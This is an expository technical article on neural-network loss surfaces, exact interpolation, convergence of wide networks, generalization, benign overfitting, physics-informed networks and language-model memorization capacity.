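In the 1990s, several papers claimed that a wide hidden layer eliminates bad local minima, meaning those with more than the minimum possible error. *Can backpropagation error surface not have local minima* (Yu, 1992) made the claim for n − 1 hidden neurons and n different inputs. *Comments on "Can backpropagation error surface not have local minima?"* (Hamey, 1994) pointed out a flaw in the proof, and Yu replied that a stronger assumption in one lemma would avoid it. *On the local minima free condition of backpropagation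 learning* (Yu and Chen, 1995) then concluded that, with n − 1 sigmoid neurons and a dummy neuron, every stationary point with more than the minimum error is unstable.

Poston and colleagues had published a related result in 1991, for networks with more sigmoid neurons than data points. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018) report in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* that Poston and colleagues showed that arbitrarily close to any choice of weights there is another from which a path of strictly decreasing error leads to a good solution. This is correct, because a tiny change can give H rank n, after which adjusting the output weights alone reduces the error to zero. Poston and colleagues also stated that there are no bad local minima, but Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers objected that they had used an unconventional definition of a local minimum. Sun, Li and colleagues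 (2020) find the same gap in Yu and Chen's proof in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*. A point can be a local minimum even if a decreasing path starts near it.

Training can miss weights that fit the data exactly, even with one data point, x = 1 with label −1, and one squaring neuron without a bias. If the neuron has input weight w and output weight c, the output is cw² and the error is (cw² + 1)². At c = 1 and w = 0 the error is 1, and no small change reduces it, because cw² cannot be negative while c is positive. Changing w to 0.1 raises the error to 1.0201, but lowering c from 1 to −100 then reduces it steadily to 0.

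Gradient descent does not take this path. With very small steps, it keeps c² − w²/2 constant, so from c = 1 and w = 0.1 it goes to a minimum at w = 0 and c ≈ 0.9975, where the error is again 1. If we draw c and w from a standard normal distribution, about 30% of the starting points lead to such a minimum.

Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, disproved the claim for sigmoid neurons too. A small example shows why extra neurons do not help. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1, with labels 0, 3 and 0. Take any number of logistic neurons, each with hidden weight 0 and bias −1, and give them equal positive output weights that make the network output 1 everywhere. The errors r_i are 1, −2 and 1, so E = 6.

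Changing the output weights or biases only shifts the constant output, which does not help because the errors add up to zero. Adding a slope does not help either, because −1·1 + 0·(−2) + 1·1 = 0. Changing a hidden weight from 0 to a small number δ also adds a term proportional to δ²x² to the neuron's output. This term is positive because the logistic function curves upward at the bias of −1. It raises the output at the inputs −1 and 1, where the output is already too high, so the error grows. The network is therefore at a local minimum, and gradient descent from nearby weights returns to the same error. The network can leave this minimum if we raise the biases to 1, where the logistic function curves downward, and reduce the output weights to keep the output at 1. The error stays at 6 during this change, and a small hidden weight then reduces it.

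These labels are special because the first and last must be equal. But Ding and colleagues prove that for logistic neurons, one input and more than five generic data points, the set of label lists that give bad local minima has positive volume, even if the hidden layer has n or more neurons. For certain labels, they also find bad local minima with most smooth activations at any width and depth, provided the last hidden layer has at least two neurons and n exceeds d²/2 + 3d/2. With only one or two data points, wide networks with suitable activations, such as the exponential function, have no bad local minima.

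A weaker statement about basins remains true. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, define a basin as a bounded, closed set of points surrounded by points with a larger error. They prove that with any continuous activation and at least n neurons, the number in Pinkus's theorem, every basin contains a global minimum. With n − 1 neurons this can fail. For any n distinct inputs on a line, there are labels and a network with a local minimum that is lower than every point around it but is not global.

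Similar results hold for deep networks. Nguyen and Hein showed in *The loss surface of deep and wide neural networks* (2017) that if one layer has more than n neurons and the later layers do not widen, almost all local minima are global. They conjectured that there were no exceptions, but Petzka and Sminchisescu constructed some. These exceptions are highly degenerate, and Petzka and Sminchisescu argue that well-chosen starting weights make them unlikely to matter. They also argue that stochastic gradient descent helps training to leave them, because it estimates the derivatives from a few data points at a time and is therefore random.

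### Bad minima of ReLU networks

For ReLU, bad local minima are easy to construct. In the XOR problem, suppose every neuron has hidden weights 0 and bias 1, and the output weights add up to ½. Every neuron is then positive at all four data points and stays positive when the weights and biases change slightly. Near these weights, the network therefore matches an affine function on the data. The best affine function for XOR is the constant ½, with E = 1, so this is a local minimum for any number of neurons. Ding and colleagues prove that if the hidden layer has more than d neurons and n is greater than d + 1, there are local minima with positive error for almost all data and labels.

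Neurons that output zero on all the data produce other local minima. If such a neuron's weighted sums are strictly negative at every data point, a small change to its parameters leaves its outputs there at zero. The best fit with k neurons, together with m − k of these inactive neurons, is therefore a local minimum for a network with m neurons. For XOR, the smallest possible E is 2 with no neurons, 1 with one and 0 with two, so any larger ReLU network has local minima at all three levels. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2024) proves more generally that if an exact fit takes K neurons and the global minima exist, the local minima of a network with m neurons have at least min(K, m) + 1 different errors.

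How much this matters depends on the starting weights. If we draw the neurons independently, the probability that they all start inactive on the data falls exponentially with m, and so does the probability that they all start positive everywhere.

### Networks with fewer than n neurons

Networks in use often have fewer than n neurons in a layer. *The loss surface of deep and wide neural networks* mentions a network with 10,000 hidden neurons for 50,000 training examples. H then cannot have rank n, and a stationary point need not fit the data exactly even if H has the largest possible rank.

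Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, show that the number of local minima for one logistic neuron can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In their example the neuron cannot fit the data. Ding and colleagues point out that if the neuron can fit the data, under the same conditions, every local minimum is global. But other networks can have bad local minima even when they can fit the data. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) gives explicit weights with which a network of two ReLU neurons fits a small dataset perfectly, and other weights at which the same network has a bad local minimum.

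Exact fitting can also be hard for methods other than gradient descent when the network must be small. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden step neurons and one output step neuron can reproduce a given set of two-valued labels. An algorithm that always decides this in time polynomial in the size of the data therefore exists only if P = NP. With n hidden neurons and arbitrary real labels, the answer to the corresponding question is always yes. For tanh, one can then choose the hidden weights at random and solve for the output weights by Gaussian elimination, which takes on the order of n³ operations in exact arithmetic.

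### Why very wide networks converge

To prove that gradient descent reaches an exact fit, one must follow it from its starting point. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, do this for ReLU networks without biases,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ c_j ReLU(w_j·x).

The output weights c_j are random signs, 1 or −1, and stay fixed in the main version of the proof. Training changes only the hidden weights, which start as standard normal numbers. The data points have length 1, and no two are parallel.

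The proof follows the n outputs u_i = f(x_i) instead of the weights. For steps so small that training is continuous in time, and with E/2 as the quantity to reduce, the outputs obey

du/dt = G(y − u), where G_ij = (x_i·x_j) × (fraction of neurons active on both x_i and x_j).

The matrix G is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the hidden weights, multiplied by its own transpose. It is invertible exactly when this derivative has rank n. Madden and Thrampoulidis used the same rank condition to obtain exact fits with about 2n/d neurons. Convergence also requires the smallest eigenvalue of G to stay well above zero throughout training. If it never falls below λ₀/2, the squared error decreases at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t).

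Here λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of G over random weights. Entry (i, j) of this average is (x_i·x_j)(½ − θ_ij/2π), where θ_ij is the angle between x_i and x_j. λ₀ is ½ for two perpendicular data points and about 0.0016 for two points at an angle of 0.01 radians. In a wide network, G starts close to its average, and it changes only when neurons switch on or off at data points.

Few neurons switch, because the hidden weights barely move. The factor 1/√m limits the speed of each w_j to √(n/m)·|y − u|. Since |y − u| shrinks exponentially, the total distance is at most

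2√n·|y − u(0)|/(λ₀√m).

The initial error |y − u(0)| is of order √n, so each w_j moves a distance of order n/(λ₀√m). The outputs can still change as much as fitting the data requires, because the small changes from all m neurons add up. Each neuron's movement is proportional to 1/√m and its effect on the output contains another factor 1/√m, so each neuron's contribution is proportional to 1/m.

A neuron can switch at x_i only if w_j·x_i starts closer to zero than the distance w_j moves. Du and colleagues show that G stays well conditioned if this distance is less than a limit of order λ₀δ/n², where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Keeping the movement of w_j below this limit requires a width m of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), which is the condition in their theorem.

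For 50,000 data points, n⁶ is about 1.6 × 10²⁸, compared with the 50,000 neurons in Pinkus's theorem. The required width is far larger when points are close together. Reducing the angle between two points from 90 degrees to 0.01 radians multiplies 1/λ₀⁴ by about nine billion. Du and colleagues used only simple probability bounds and expected better ones to lower the required width.

Madden and Thrampoulidis credit Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, among others, with tightening the analysis. One of their results is that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix at the start of training is positive with probability above 1 − δ if m exceeds 2‖X‖² log(n/δ)/λ. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average matrix, and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which the table of data points stretches a vector. For random points on a sphere with n much larger than d, ‖X‖² is of order n/d, so the required width can be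 far below n if λ is not too small. This result covers only the start of training, and a convergence proof also has to limit how far the weights move.

These theorems explain convergence for networks whose hidden weights hardly change, so that training resembles fitting a linear model. Ding and colleagues cite numerical evidence that practical training behaves differently. The proofs therefore do not fully explain why networks of ordinary width so often reach zero training error.

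### The surface of exact fits

A network with p parameters that fits n labels satisfies n equations in p unknowns. If σ is smooth, Sard's theorem implies that for almost every list of labels, the derivative of the outputs has rank n at every exact fit. Each equation then removes one dimension, so the exact fits, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension p − n. Constantinescu and Popescu take this result from Cooper, who proved it for networks of any architecture. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a network with n smooth neurons has 153.7 million parameters, and its exact fits form a surface of 153.65 million dimensions.

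Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface*, analyse a network for XOR with seven parameters. It has one hidden logistic neuron, direct connections from the inputs to the output, and a logistic function at the output. The targets are 0.1 and 0.9. Once the hidden neuron's bias w₀ and weights w₁ and w₂ are chosen, four linear equations determine the other four parameters, unless w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 or w₁ + w₂ + 2w₀ = 0. The exact fits therefore form a three-dimensional surface, as expected with seven parameters and four equations.

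All the other stationary points of this network are saddle points, from which the error can both rise and fall. When all seven weights started at zero, training on the four patterns together made no progress, but training on one pattern at a time reached almost zero error. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers infer from the saddle points' zero volume that training reaches an exact fit with probability one, but zero volume alone does not guarantee this. For example, the only stationary point of the function x³ is not a minimum, yet gradient descent with small steps converges to it from every nearby positive x.

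At an exact fit where the derivative has rank n, the error curves upward in n independent directions and is flat to second order in the other p − n. Constantinescu and Popescu state this for every exact fit of a network with one hidden layer, but the claim can fail for exceptional labels. For example, if all the labels are zero, a network with all weights zero fits them, but its derivative has rank at most 1.

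Some movement along the surface leaves the function unchanged. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's hidden weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves every output the same, which accounts for one dimension per neuron. Moving along most of the remaining dimensions changes the network's values away from the data.

The starting point and the choice of which weights to train therefore decide which exact fit gradient descent reaches. Suppose that two fixed hidden neurons output 1 and 2 on a single data point with label 5. The output weights c₁ and c₂ fit the point exactly when c₁ + 2c₂ = 5. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the direction (1, 2), so from (0, 0) it ends at (1, 2), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares, while from (1, 0) it ends at (1.8, 1.6). Du and colleagues note a similar effect in wide ReLU networks. Training only the hidden weights and training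 only the output weights both lead to zero training error, but the two resulting networks compute different functions.

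## What an exact fit says about new inputs

An exact fit determines a network's values at the n data points, but people usually train networks for use on other inputs. Pinkus's theorem guarantees nothing about those inputs, which we can prove from the theorem itself. If we add a new point x* with an arbitrary label z to the data, we have n + 1 distinct points, so some network with n + 1 neurons fits all of them. This network fits the original data exactly and has the value z at x*, so an exact fit to the original data is compatible with every possible value at x*. If the network has an output bias, n neurons are enough, because by Petersen and Zech's version of the theorem such a network can fit n + 1 points.

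The argument also works for many new inputs at once. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If no test image is also a training image, a network with 60,000 neurons can label every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. Another network of the same size can label all 60,000 images correctly, and both networks have zero training error.

### Two networks for XOR

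The XOR data do not determine the value at the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5). The earlier ReLU network, which projects the points with w = (1, 2), has the value 1 there. Now project them with w = (1, −2) instead, so that t = u − 2v:

| Point | t | Label |
|---|---:|---:|
| (0, 1) | −2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The same recipe then gives the network

g = ReLU(t + 3) − 2·ReLU(t + 2) + ReLU(t + 1) + ReLU(t).

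The network's values at the four points are 1, 2 − 2 = 0, 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 and 4 − 6 + 2 + 1 = 1, as required. At the centre, t is −0.5 and its value is 2.5 − 3 + 0.5 = 0.

The two networks differ only in the direction of projection, and the proof of the theorem works for any direction that separates the data points. XOR is defined only for binary inputs, so neither value at the centre is wrong. If f is the earlier network, then (1 − λ)f + λg also fits the four points for every number λ, and its value at the centre is 1 − λ. With λ = −9, this network has seven neurons and outputs 10 at the centre.

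In *Approximation capability of interpolation neural networks* (2010), Cao, Lin and Xu point out that not every interpolating network approximates the target well. But they prove that for any distinct data points, some network fits them exactly and is also close to the best possible approximation.

A simpler version follows from results already proved. Let a be a network within ε of the target throughout a region. For each data point x_i, let Φ_i be a network that equals 1 at x_i and 0 at the other data points. By Pinkus's theorem, n shared neurons are enough for all the Φ_i. If r_i is the amount by which a falls short of the target at x_i, the network

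a + r₁Φ₁ + … + r_nΦ_n

fits the data exactly. Its error in the region is at most ε(1 + K), where K is the largest value of |Φ₁| + … + |Φ_n| there. K depends on the data points but not on ε, so a better approximation a makes the total error as small as desired. To choose a, however, one has to know the target between the data points.

### Networks that fit random labels

Networks with zero training error often do well on new inputs, but the exact fit alone cannot be the reason. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that such networks cannot fit data that have no pattern. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with labels drawn at random from the ten classes, without adjusting the training settings for the random labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without regularization (measures against overfitting).

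| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| small Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| small AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| one hidden layer of 512 neurons | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With random labels there is nothing to learn, so we can expect at most about 10% accuracy on the test images. The networks still fitted the training labels almost perfectly. The network with one hidden layer did so with about a hundredth of the neurons in Pinkus's theorem, although a correct answer only requires the right output to be the largest, while the theorem requires exact values. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the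 training images and 0.11% on the test images. Trained on the true labels without regularization, it reached 59.80% on the test images.

The ability to fit the training data therefore cannot explain good performance on new inputs, since the same network fit both the true and the random labels. Bounds based on VC dimension cannot explain it either. They limit the gap between training and test error for all the functions an architecture can represent, whatever the labels. For small Inception with random labels the gap was about 90 percentage points, so any such bound must be at least that large, which is too large to explain good performance with the true labels.

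Regularization does not fully explain why a network that fits its training data exactly also does well on new inputs. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the test images when trained with random cropping and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and only about three points less without them.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that training reached the fits to random labels in the experiment, which counts against the idea that it reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can represent. They also argue that if noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong on 10% of new inputs, a classifier with zero training error will be wrong on at least 10% of them too, so the gap between its two error rates is at least 10 percentage points, however large the training set.

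### Simplicity as an explanation

Zhang and colleagues concluded that their results required a new understanding of generalization, meaning performance on new inputs. Wilson (2025) disagrees in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, using the example of a polynomial of degree 150 fitted with a penalty on its coefficients that increases with the degree. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, because higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. The same method can also fit pure noise by using the higher powers. The penalty favors lower powers without ruling out higher ones, and Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias.

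The random-label result is not specific to neural networks either. Wilson reports that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that assigns probabilities directly to functions, also fits CIFAR-10 with no training error when some labels have been altered. Its test accuracy declines gradually as more labels are altered.

The theory that Wilson relies on is decades old. Before looking at the data, assign a probability P(h) to every classifier h on a list. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples, every h on the list satisfies

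test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where test error means the probability of a wrong answer on a new example. If P gives more probability to classifiers with shorter descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the length of h's description in bits. The number of parameters does not appear, and neither does the number of other classifiers that would fit the data.

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a network that fits the data exactly and compresses to 10,000 bits has a test error of at most about 26%. Almost no random labelling can be fitted exactly by a network with a description much shorter than the 166,000 bits needed to specify the labels. At that length the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The bound therefore distinguishes between the two runs of the experiment, which VC dimension cannot do. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error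 of a network with millions of parameters.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such explanations assume what most needs explaining. The bound is small only if the trained network has a short description under the P chosen in advance, and whether a short description can fit the data depends on the data. What counts as short also depends on the description language. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalization without an assumption of this kind. They consider several justifications for it, such as that the world is simple or that people collect and label data in ways that produce simple patterns, but endorse none.

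Wilson's bound remains valid despite the objection, and it can certify a particular network after training. But the objection shows that the bound does not explain why images and their labels allow short descriptions, or why training finds those descriptions.

### Which exact fit training selects

In the earlier example with two output weights, gradient descent from zero ended at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm fit. The same happens in every linear model f(x) = w·x with more weights than data points. Starting from w = 0, each step adds multiples of the data points to w, so w is always a linear combination of them. If w is the exact fit that gradient descent reaches, any other exact fit is w + v, where v is at right angles to every data point and therefore to w. By Pythagoras, the squared length of w + v is |w|² + |v|², which is larger than |w|².

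Minimum-norm fits can predict well. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues computed one from the similarities between images and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform lowered the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. So a smaller norm does not always mean better predictions, at least when the inputs are represented differently. They call the minimum norm "only a very small piece" of the explanation.

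Much less is known when training also changes the hidden weights. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that ReLU networks reach the minimum-norm fit if the data points are exactly at right angles to each other. It also cites a counterexample with three data points in three dimensions, which raised doubts about whether any general description exists. For high-dimensional data, the paper gives a complete description for networks with one or two neurons, under certain conditions, and measures how far their fits are from the minimum norm.

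When the input is a single number t, we can work out what the minimum-norm ReLU network looks like, whether or not gradient descent reaches it. In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) study networks that add any number of neurons c·ReLU(wt + b) to a straight line. Among the networks that fit the data exactly, they choose the one with the smallest sum of the squares of all c, w and b. The line's two coefficients do not count towards this norm.

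Of all the choices of c, w and b that give a neuron the same function, the one with c² = w² + b² has the smallest sum of squares, which is 2|c|√(w² + b²). The neuron has a kink at τ = −b/w, where it changes the slope of the network by |cw|. In these terms, its cost is

2 · |change in slope| · √(1 + τ²).

The minimum-norm network therefore bends as little as possible in total, and bending costs more at kinks farther from zero.

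The XOR labels are 0, 1, 1 and 0 at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The earlier network joins the four points with straight lines, so its slope falls by 1 at t = 1 and again at t = 2. These two kinks give a weight penalty of 2(√2 + √5), or about 7.30. The function t − 2·ReLU(t − 1.5) also fits the points, but it has a single kink and a penalty of 4√3.25, or about 7.21, which is the minimum. Minimizing this penalty therefore selects, from infinitely many exact fits, one that reaches 1.5 at t = 1.5, although no label is above 1.

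However, gradient descent may not be essential for good generalization. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until they fit the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new inputs as trained ones. According to Wilson, this is because weights that fit the data and generalize well occupy far more volume than weights that fit the data and generalize badly. This is consistent with the added-point argument, which shows that bad fits exist but not that they are common.

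### When fitting noise does harm

Real labels contain errors, and an exact fit reproduces them. Researchers call this overfitting benign if the test error still approaches the lowest possible value as the amount of data grows, tempered if the error stays above that value but remains bounded, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) stresses that benign overfitting is a property of a sequence of learning problems, not of a single network.

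Noise can be harmless in high dimensions because a network can correct its value at one data point without affecting most other inputs. Recall the neurons ReLU(x_i·x − ¾) for well-separated data points on a sphere, each active only near its own point. Let a be any good approximation of the target, and let y_i be the noisy labels. The function

a(x) + Σ 4(y_i − a(x_i))·ReLU(x_i·x − ¾)

fits every noisy label exactly. In 3,072 dimensions, practically all of the sphere lies outside the regions where the added neurons are active, so at almost every new input the function equals a(x). Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a similar result by Bartlett and colleagues for high-dimensional linear regression, where the minimum-norm fit is the sum of a simple part, which predicts well, and a spiky part, which absorbs the noise.

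With one input, a narrow spike at each noisy data point would do the same, but narrow spikes require large changes in slope, so the minimum-norm network does not have them. Joshi and colleagues placed the inputs at random on an interval and added noise to the labels. In this setting, joining neighbouring points with straight lines leads to tempered overfitting. The minimum-norm network has additional peaks, like the one at t = 1.5 in the example. Its average absolute error stays bounded with high probability, but its average squared error tends to infinity.

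A rough calculation shows why. A peak is about H times higher than usual only if the lines on both sides are about H times steeper. This happens when the two data points that determine each line are about H times closer together than usual. For random inputs, the probability that both pairs are this close is of order 1/H². Peaks of height about H therefore contribute about H/H² = 1/H to the average absolute error, which is negligible when H is large. But they contribute about H²/H² = 1 to the average squared error, so peaks of height 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on all contribute equally, and larger datasets contain higher peaks.

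If the inputs are evenly spaced, no two points are unusually close, and Joshi and colleagues prove that the overfitting is tempered for squared error too. They also note that, under mild assumptions, the network converges to the target if training balances the error on the training data against the size of the weights instead of requiring an exact fit.

Recent work has studied other settings:

- *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks require many more input coordinates than data points. It examines the case of a fixed number of coordinates, which is often more realistic.
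- *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) analyses linear regression on data that vary especially strongly in one direction. In one of its settings, the error can grow without limit as the ratio of inputs to data points increases, but only if the target depends on that direction. Otherwise the overfitting is tempered.
- *Deep lifts* (2026) allows an adversary to alter a fraction ε of the labels by a bounded amount. For sufficiently large networks, its bound on the error levels off at a value proportional to ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

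Exact fitting is also connected to double descent, in which a model's test error first falls as parameters are added, then rises until the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. At that point, a network with a fixed hidden layer of n neurons and an invertible hidden-layer matrix has only one exact fit, and its output weights may be very large. If the output weights are chosen to have the smallest norm that gives an exact fit, adding neurons can lower this norm but cannot raise it, since the new neurons' output weights could all be zero.

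### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed neural network is trained to approximate the solution of a differential equation instead of fitting labels. Training reduces the network's error in satisfying the equation at a finite set of sampled points, along with any error in the boundary conditions. An exact fit then means that the network satisfies the equation exactly at every sampled point.

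In January 2026, Langer, in *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants* (2026), showed how little this guarantees. One of the examples is an equation of the form f′(z) = 2 with f(0) = 1, whose only solution is 1 + 2z. Suppose that the smallest sampled point is 0.1. The network

f(z) = ReLU(z + 1) + ReLU(z − 0.05)

has the right value at 0 and slope 2 at every sampled point, so its training error is zero. But from z = 0.05 on, its value is too low by 0.05. With three neurons the error can be as large as we like. The network

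f(z) = ReLU(2z + 1) + 500·ReLU(z − 0.02) − 500·ReLU(z − 0.04)

also has zero training error, and it is too high by 10 at every sampled point. It climbs steeply between 0.02 and 0.04, where training never checks the slope.

Langer proves that if the width is unlimited and some network minimizes the training error, then infinitely many do, including some arbitrarily far from the true solution of the differential equation. The theorem holds for sufficiently deep ReLU networks and for networks with smooth activations that have enough nonzero derivatives at some point. Langer constructs a network Φ that is not zero everywhere but is zero at all the sampled points, along with all the derivatives that appear in the equation. Adding any multiple of Φ to a network therefore leaves its training error unchanged.

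A variant of the method replaces derivatives with differences between values at neighbouring grid points. Φ then only has to be zero at the grid points and nonzero at one other point. Langer obtains such a Φ directly from Pinkus's Theorem 5.1, which is the added-point argument with all the original labels equal to zero.

In the variant, however, if the difference equations have a unique solution, every network with zero training error matches that solution at the grid points and can be wrong only between them. With grid points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the three-neuron network would have a nonzero training error, because its average slope between 0 and 0.1 is 102 instead of 2.

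Langer's *Non-Uniqueness of Solutions in Neural Variational Methods* (May 2026) extended the argument to any training error that depends only on finitely many linear measurements of the network, such as values, derivatives or weighted averages. If all these measurements are zero for some nonzero network Φ, then f and f + λΦ have the same training error for every λ. Ordinary training on n labelled points is a special case in which the measurements are the network's values at those points.

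The extension also covers methods that do not check the equation point by point. The Deep Ritz method, for instance, minimizes a function's energy, which it estimates from sampled points. For Poisson's equation, the energy of a function f at each point is half its squared slope minus ζf, where ζ is a given function. A network can be flat at every sampled point and have arbitrarily large values there with the same sign as ζ. The estimated energy therefore has no lower bound, although the true energy has a minimum.

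These results do not show that training usually ends at a bad solution, and they assume unrestricted weights. If training penalizes large weights, f and f + λΦ no longer have the same total loss, and Langer leaves open whether such a penalty makes the solution unique.

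## How large language models compare with the construction

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. In this stage, called pretraining, every position in the training text is an example, with the preceding text as the input and the next token as the label. A network built by Pinkus's method could fit every example with one neuron per example, but its outputs on new texts could be anything. Could a real model also be just a table of stored answers?

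### Neurons and training examples

A language model's neurons are in its feed-forward blocks, one in each layer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts them by multiplying the number of layers by the width of a block. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, or about 2.3 million neurons. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives the size of the model's training text as 15.6 trillion tokens, so there are 6.8 million tokens per neuron.

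DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, is much larger. DeepSeek reports 1.6 trillion parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens. Each of the model's 61 layers has 385 small feed-forward blocks, called experts, with 3,072 neurons each, but only seven experts per layer are used for any one token. The table also includes OLMo 2 32B, from the research institute Ai2, which was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page.

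| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Training tokens | Tokens per neuron |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 2 32B | 1.8 million | up to 6 trillion | up to 3.4 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 million | 15.6 trillion | 6.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72 million | over 32 trillion | over 440,000 |

None of these models has nearly enough neurons for Pinkus's construction, which needs one for each distinct input. Some texts occur more than once, which lowers the number needed, but it is implausible that they repeat often enough to make up the difference.

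A network that adapts its hidden weights to the labels can fit the data exactly with far fewer than n neurons, so a small neuron count does not rule out an exact fit. The number of bits in the parameters sets a stricter limit. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B has 1.12 trillion bits, or 0.07 per training token, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have at most 0.8 per token. Storing even a choice between two equally likely tokens takes one bit, so neither model could store arbitrary answers for its whole training text. But real text has regularities, and a model that has learned them needs fewer bits to reproduce it.

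Pinkus's theorem also does not apply to a language model as a whole, because the model stacks dozens of layers. In each layer, a component called attention combines information from different positions in the text, with weights that depend on the text. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately and passes the result to the next layer. The theorem describes at most a single block. By the earlier result on gated units without biases, a block of Llama's width could produce any outputs at 28,672 distinct input vectors, provided that none is zero or the opposite of another. But those vectors come from other layers and change during training.

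### Why the best predictor keeps an error

Pinkus's theorem assumes one label for each input, but in text the same words can have different continuations. Suppose that "My favourite colour is" occurs ten times in the training data, seven times before "blue" and three times before "green". A language model therefore assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training minimizes the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "blue" probability p and "green" 1 − p, the average for these ten examples is

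−0.7·ln p − 0.3·ln(1 − p).

The average loss is smallest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave "blue" a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 1.39, even though "blue" is the most common answer. The best predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies, and its average loss is still above zero.

A model that predicts probabilities could still be a table, because a table can store frequencies. Long contexts usually occur only once, so the observed frequency of the token that follows them is 1. A model's probabilities are always below 1 because it computes them from finite outputs with exponential functions, but a large enough table could bring the loss on these contexts as close to zero as desired. Such a table could do very badly on new text, where no predictor can have a lower expected loss than the uncertainty of the text itself.

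The loss in actual pretraining stays far from zero. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), a GPT-2-sized model with 124 million parameters had a training loss of 2.99 after processing about 48 billion tokens. This corresponds to a typical probability of 5% for the correct token. The loss comes from both the unpredictability of the text and whatever a model of this size failed to learn, but it doesn't show how much comes from each.

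### How many bits a parameter stores

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure a model's memory by how much the model helps compress its training data. If a model gives a token probability q, anyone who has the model can store that token in log₂(1/q) bits with an ideal code. Without the model, a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 11 bits. If the trained model gives that token a probability of ½, storing it takes only one bit, so the model must hold the other ten.

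They first trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 random tokens. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the datasets grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. The paper's main estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter. Across all the models, the average was 3.51 with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the storage for each parameter raised the capacity by only 9%. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

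A model can also save bits by learning patterns in real text. Morris and colleagues therefore compare each model with a reference model trained on much more text. They count the bits the model saves beyond the reference model as unintended memorization, and the rest as generalization. On web text without duplicates, models memorized individual sequences until they reached capacity. As the datasets grew further, the models memorized individual sequences less and predicted new text better. With the largest datasets, they completed training sequences word for word about as often as sequences they had never seen.

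At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B could memorize about 252 billion bits, or 0.016 bits per training token. This is only a rough estimate, because the 3.6 figure comes from models at least 3,500 times smaller.

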